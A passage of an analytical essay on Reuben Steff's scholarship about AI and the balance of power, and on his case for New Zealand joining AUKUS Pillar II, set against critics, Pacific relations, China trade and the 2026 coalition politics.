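- The state: how different governments use technology, with chapters on Russian information warfare and on American drones under George W. Bush.
- State and society: what technology does to individuals and groups other than states, with chapters on 3D-printed guns and deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images.

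The third level is the loosest, and it includes a chapter on "smart" water points for poor communities. But the scheme helps readers see why one technology can raise several problems. A deepfake of a president, for example, might be one citizen's prank, government propaganda or the start of a crisis between two nuclear powers.

### What Burton, Soare and Abbasi contributed

Like Steff, Burton took a master's degree and a doctorate at Otago. Lancaster University's *Professor Joe Burton* page also lists work as a ministerial adviser in New Zealand and Britain. Burton specialises in cyber conflict. UNU-CRIS's *Burton, Joe* page lists a 2018 book by Burton on why NATO outlived the Cold War. After Waikato, Burton held posts in Brussels, St Andrews and Nottingham before joining Lancaster in July 2023 as professor of international security.

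Burton wrote the book's historical opening chapter, *Histories of technologies*, and co-wrote the one on Bush's drones. The opening chapter is a useful corrective to the more excited claims of 2018. Technological determinists believe that technology drives history, while other scholars argue that societies shape the technology they use. Burton took a position between them and concluded that technology is only ever likely to be "one variable among many others" in great historical changes. For example, Reagan's missile defence programme put pressure on the Soviet Union, but the Soviet system also had deep weaknesses.

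Burton was also cautious about the idea of sudden revolutions. AI had gone through bursts of enthusiasm since the 1950s, followed by "AI winters" when computing power and data ran short. Its achievements in the 2020s would therefore build on decades of earlier work. This is an accurate account of AI's development, but a technology that takes 70 years to mature can still change armies quickly once it works.

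Soare, then an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, wrote the conclusion and a chapter on how political systems shape technology. In 2018, Steff and Burton had left open whether democracies or authoritarian states would make better use of AI, and suggested that China and Russia might gain from having fewer scruples about citizens' data. Soare saw a possible advantage for democracies, because people who can exchange information freely may innovate more. She warned that authoritarian states could undermine this advantage by spreading disinformation through the same open platforms.

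Soare now works at Lancaster too. According to the *Dr Simona Soare* page of RUSI, a British defence think tank, she is Professor of Strategy and Technology and leads research on AI safety and on how people and AI work together in defence. Lancaster University's *Dr Simona Soare* page lists her as a senior lecturer, a lower rank, so one of the two pages is probably out of date. Lancaster lists both her and Burton on a project about malicious online cultures that runs until February 2027.

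Khusrow Abbasi and Steff co-wrote the chapter on the US–China military balance. Little public information about Abbasi exists beyond that chapter, and how the two divided the work is unknown.

### Two chapters on the balance of power

By 2020 Steff had become much more cautious about buying AI. Albasar (2023), in a review of *Emerging Technologies and International Security*, gives the fullest account of his chapter on small states. Steff warned that these states might wrongly believe AI would be cheap and easy to get on the international market, a view close to the one he had given the Asia Media Centre in 2018. States that believed this could come to depend on the major powers for their technology, which in the long run might help produce a bipolar system, one dominated by two great powers.

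The chapter with Abbasi is in a part of the book that treated AI as an enabler, which improves many weapons and decisions but isn't itself a weapon. Albasar summarised it together with James Johnson's chapter on American innovation, so some of the argument may be Johnson's alone. American defence planners expected AI to transform the military balance and feared falling behind China, so they wanted to keep their first-mover advantage. The chapters questioned the popular comparison with the space race, a contest between two superpowers. They argued that AI would narrow the gaps among the great powers, and between them and technologically advanced smaller states, which suggested a multipolar contest.

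One chapter warned of a world divided between two suppliers, while the others predicted that power would spread. Both could happen, because many countries can learn to use AI but only a few can build the most advanced systems. Steff's warning concerned countries that confuse these two abilities.

Later writers have found evidence for each view. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from the Singapore institute RSIS, reported that the United States and China still led in developing models, but that some small states were gaining influence by finding a place in the supply chain or helping to write the rules. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) called AI independence unattainable for middle powers and advised them to form partnerships. That is close to Steff's position in 2020, but not to his hopes of June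 2018.

Steff and Abbasi's emphasis on the US–China contest has also held up. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, observed that both governments regard AI as a key factor in the future military balance. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argued that whether AI changes that balance will depend partly on the organisation, culture and doctrine of armed forces. Steff and Burton made the same point with their example of the aircraft carrier.

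Albasar called the book excellent and especially liked its argument that standard theories of international relations can't account for emerging technologies, while noting that it mostly works within realism. This is especially true of the part containing Steff's chapters, which rely on the balance of power and the number of great powers. The editors wanted new theory, but those chapters mainly apply an old one to AI. Albasar also criticised Soare for leaving out how Western AI can reinforce gender and racial inequalities.

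Albasar also complained that much of the discussion was hypothetical, because armies had not fully fielded the systems in question. That was fair for autonomous swarms, but less so for AI in general. In 2018, Steff and Burton had already pointed to Project Maven, which American forces were using to identify targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria.

Albasar also argued that the balance of power had lost some of its meaning, and that scholars should pay more attention to guerrillas, proxy forces and hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with tactics such as sabotage and disinformation. That was an odd conclusion in autumn 2023, when Russia and Ukraine were fighting the largest war between states in Europe since 1945.

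## The argument that New Zealand needs allied military technology

In a 2020 book chapter, Steff warned that small states might wrongly expect AI to be cheap and easy to buy. By 2023 he was proposing that New Zealand address this problem by joining AUKUS Pillar II. AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the partners share other advanced military technology, including AI, quantum computing, cyber tools, undersea systems and hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound.

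A Labour government first raised the idea of joining Pillar II. In March 2023 Andrew Little, then defence minister, revealed that New Zealand was exploring an American invitation to join. That July the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the "door is open", according to The Conversation's *The defence dilemma facing NZ's next government*.

### Why Steff wants New Zealand to join

Steff made his case in *The strategic case for New Zealand to join AUKUS Pillar 2* (2024), an article in the Australian Journal of International Affairs. He complained that critics dominated the debate and rarely admitted that joining might bring benefits. He mainly argues that New Zealand's forces need Pillar 2 technologies to keep operating with like-minded forces, above all those of Australia, the country's only formal military ally. He expects these technologies to be critical in future wars.

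Steff wrote in *AUKUS + NZ = win-win*, a 2023 article for the Lowy Institute, that without Pillar II New Zealand's military would "literally not be able to keep up in the field" and would become a liability to Australia, even in disaster relief.

An example, which is not Steff's, shows how New Zealand could lose the ability to share data quickly with an ally. New Zealand has bought four P-8 Poseidon patrol aircraft, a type Australia also flies. If one of them detects a submarine, an Australian frigate can use the information at once, provided both crews have the same encrypted data link and compatible software. But if Australia moves to a new network that also combines reports from drones and seabed sensors, and New Zealand doesn't, the New Zealand crew may have to read out positions over the radio.

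In an early 2025 podcast with the New Zealand news service BusinessDesk, Steff compared armies that fall behind to cavalry riding against tanks in the First World War. He added that New Zealand could not create the new technologies on its own, which is clearly right. But the comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Germany built only about twenty tanks and still fought on for two years after British tanks first appeared. The American army arrived in France without tanks, and its tank crews fought mostly in French ones. Allies in a hurry will often hand over equipment, though joining a military network at short notice is probably harder than learning to use an ally's tanks.

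Steff also hopes that Pillar II would help New Zealand's technology industry. *The Strategic Case for New Zealand to Join AUKUS*, an article in the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat, makes this argument at more length. Steff very probably wrote it, because it shares several sentences with the Lowy article, which the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs (NZIIA) lists under his name. The Diplomat article cited the latest ChatGPT as a sign of how much AI would matter to modern economies, and warned that New Zealand would have less access to such technology if it rejected Pillar II. But New Zealanders could already use ChatGPT even though their country was not in AUKUS. A military partnership is more likely to help the few firms that sell to armed forces. Steff named some firms that might contribute, in fields such as rocket launching and cybersecurity.

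His last argument is that AUKUS, which he sees as part of a regional response to China's military build-up, may deter Chinese aggression by giving China more to lose from it. This is external hard balancing, or close to it, and it is in tension with his work on missile defence, in which he and Khoo argued that one state's protective measures lead its rivals to arm. Steff could reply that China began arming first, since its military spending grew tenfold between 1990 and 2020, before AUKUS existed, according to the Diplomat article. That is a good answer to the charge that AUKUS began the competition, but AUKUS could still make it worse. New Zealand's own effect would be very small either way.

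### Does distance still protect New Zealand?

Steff set these arguments in a wider account of New Zealand's position in his 2025 book, *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*. According to the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs' summary, great power competition, multipolar disorder and several overlapping crises are undermining the rules-based system that the country has relied on since 1945. Steff calls the South Pacific an area of "existential importance" to New Zealand. He wants New Zealanders to accept what their geography requires before they choose what to do.

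In a 2024 article in The Pacific Review, Steff had already described New Zealand's response to China as balancing. In *The End of New Zealand's Asymmetrical Hedge*, Nicholas Ross Smith, a critic of joining Pillar II, described a long period of hedging, in which New Zealand expanded its trade with China while staying inside the American-led security system. He saw only a tentative move towards balancing since late 2023.

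Steff argued more urgently in his Wellington lecture in October 2026. According to the announcement on lectures.nz, he said AI and other advanced technologies are making geographical distance matter less, while New Zealand still has an "industrial-age government in an intelligence age". He also blamed the country's position on decades of low defence investment, stagnant productivity and the loss of skilled people overseas. He thinks New Zealand has fewer choices than it believes and less time to make them.

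The argument holds for some dangers. A hacker can reach Wellington as easily as Sydney, and AI makes hacking and propaganda easier. But an invading army would still have to cross thousands of kilometres of ocean, and AI does little to change that. The Chinese warships that sailed around Australia in early 2025 showed that China's navy can reach the region, but they were ordinary ships. Distance still protects New Zealand well against conquest, but much less against spying, economic pressure or an attack on its trade routes.

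It is also uncertain how much safety Australia can provide. Wallis and Powles (2024) report in *The Australia-New Zealand alliance* that the Australian strategist Hugh White thinks New Zealand seriously overestimates Australia's military weight, now and in the future. If White is right, keeping up with Australian forces is worth less than Steff assumes, though Australia is still New Zealand's closest ally.

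### New Zealand's standing in the Pacific

Oliver Sinclair, a lawyer studying international relations, opposes joining AUKUS Pillar II but sets aside the usual objections about nuclear policy and independence. In *Why New Zealand should not join AUKUS Pillar II*, Sinclair (2025) argued that New Zealand has unusual influence in the Pacific because island peoples see Māori and Pacific values in its politics. In one survey, 63% of Tongans trusted New Zealand most as a partner, ahead of Australia, the United States and China. In Samoa, 95% of respondents called its influence positive. Sinclair thinks joining a group of English-speaking powers would put this influence at risk, and that larger countries cannot buy the same trust.

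In a related article in the journal that published Steff's, Smith and Lauren Bland argued that the AUKUS debate had overlooked Pacific relationships. Nanaia Mahuta, foreign minister until 2023, had pursued a Māori foreign policy aimed mainly at the Pacific, in which Smith and Bland saw a deeper alignment with the island states. They also think the true existential threat to New Zealand and its neighbours is climate change, not China's rise. If they are right, relying on Australia and the United States for protection against China would not address that threat.

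Marco de Jong, a Samoan New Zealand academic who also wrote for that issue, added that several Pacific leaders worry about militarisation. They might see Pillar II as a step away from the anti-nuclear commitments New Zealand shares with them, because the same pact supplies Australia's submarines.

These critics are right that Steff's case deals mainly with Australia and China and less with the islands. But while the surveys show that New Zealand has trust to lose, they don't show that it would lose that trust by joining Pillar II. In July 2026 Fiji committed itself to a mutual defence treaty with Australia, the Ocean of Peace Alliance, even though Australia is a full member of AUKUS. Fiji and Australia left open the possibility of other Pacific states joining, and the New Zealand Government's *NZ to explore joining Fiji-Australia defence alliance* (2026) announced talks on doing so. Fiji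 is only one country, and Sinclair argues that New Zealand does better than Australia because it is different. Still, the treaty makes it unlikely that Pillar II alone would ruin New Zealand's position.

### China and independence

About 30% of New Zealand's exports go to China. Steff accepts that joining AUKUS Pillar II could put some of that trade at risk, but thinks New Zealanders may be willing to "put up with some material pain" for their principles and can find other markets. If China cut its purchases by a fifth, for example, New Zealand would lose about 6% of its exports until it found other buyers. The country could absorb that loss, but some farmers might go out of business. Woodward, in *Should New Zealand Join AUKUS Pillar II?*, pointed out that nobody had yet given the public a proper estimate of the damage or the cost of the technology.

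China's ambassador objected that Pillar II could not be separated from the submarine pact and called AUKUS a nuclear-based military alliance, the NZ Herald reported. In June 2025 the former prime minister Helen Clark and other senior political figures warned the government in an open letter against closer alignment with projects such as Pillar II, according to Chatham House's *New Zealand should rethink its pivot towards the US* (2025).

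So far New Zealand has moved closer to the United States without losing the Chinese market. It joined several American-led military groupings in the first half of 2025. A year later, *New Zealand's Two-Track China Policy* (Fifield, 2026) still described the country's economic dependence on China as deep. China has condemned AUKUS by name and may react more strongly to it, but the record suggests China will tolerate considerable practical cooperation.

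Macaulay (2026) warned in *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS* that shared surveillance systems can make a country technically and politically dependent on its allies, because the host of a network controls how it gathers and filters data. Steff would probably agree that shared technology creates dependence, since the Diplomat article described how choosing American or Chinese technology ties a buyer to later products from the same side. He and Macaulay differ over how much this dependence matters when the supplier is a friendly country. Steff thinks New Zealand will have to depend on some other country and should choose which one while it can.

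### Is membership necessary?

Alexander Gillespie, a law professor at Waikato, and Robert Patman of Otago argued early on that New Zealand had ways other than AUKUS to get new military technology. *Approach with caution* (Gillespie and Patman, 2023) listed New Zealand's good relations with Australia and the United States, its growing links with NATO and its place in Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes Britain and Canada. Patman later added that New Zealand could raise defence spending and strengthen its ties with Australia outside AUKUS.

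Events since then have mostly favoured them. In 2025 New Zealand joined groupings including Operation Olympic Defender, which deals with war in space, and Project Overmatch, in which allies cooperate on advanced digital technology for naval warfare, according to NZIIA's *As Luxon heads to China, his government's pivot toward the US*. Overmatch covers much of what Steff said New Zealand needed from Pillar II. The government also plans to spend NZ$100–300 million on long-range surveillance drones and NZ$300–600 million on space systems. Macaulay thinks these plans match Pillar II priorities so closely that New Zealand may be aligning itself with AUKUS in all but name.

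Steff's warning that New Zealand might be pushed out of Five Eyes looks especially doubtful. New Zealand stayed in Five Eyes even after the United States suspended its security obligations to the country in 1986 over the ban on nuclear ships, and a disagreement over Pillar II would be much milder.

Membership in Pillar II could still be useful, because a partner might see new systems earlier and have some say in their design, while a country outside would have to fit in with whatever the members chose. But the pact has had no clear procedure for admitting new members, so nobody knows what New Zealand would be allowed to see. Steff makes a reasonable case that joining would make it easier to work with Australia, but he hasn't shown that New Zealand's forces couldn't do so without joining.

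### Where the decision stands

New Zealand has not joined Pillar II. The National-led government that took office in late 2023 explored joining with some enthusiasm, and the foreign ministry wrote of "opportunities" for the defence industry in a confidential briefing. In February 2026 the government said it was still only assessing Pillar II, and it seems to have announced no decision since.

It is unlikely to announce one soon. The governing coalition fell short of a majority in the November 2026 election and needs the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Chapman (2026), in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*, reported that the parties were still talking on 1 December. Christopher Luxon is caretaker prime minister, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or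 spoiler?*, did not expect a new government before the new year. By convention, caretaker governments in New Zealand avoid major new commitments.

### Getting AI without an alliance

In 2018 Steff expected AI to be on sale almost immediately, but he also warned that countries might restrict access to it. Events in 2026 gave some support to both points.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This supports the warning, because customers lost access to a commercial product when one government department objected to it. It is weaker support for joining Pillar II, because Anthropic had to withdraw the models rather than refuse them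 to particular countries, so it isn't clear that membership would have helped.

Other AI models can be downloaded and run on a country's own computers, where a foreign government can't switch them off. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these was only about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. That is close to what Steff had hoped for in 2018. But the leading downloadable model was Chinese, and the best American one was about six months behind. A New Zealand ministry that wanted to connect its systems to American networks would probably have to choose the American model. This gives some support to Steff's prediction that the technology world would split in two, though a six-month delay is a fairly small disadvantage.

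A general model is also very different from an allied military system. New Zealand's forces could use a downloaded model to summarise reports or write software for a drone, but they would still need other governments to provide secret recordings of Chinese submarines, the encryption keys for an Australian data link and permission to connect to that link. New Zealand already gets some help of this kind through Five Eyes and its alliance with Australia, so the value of Pillar II depends on how much more its members would share.
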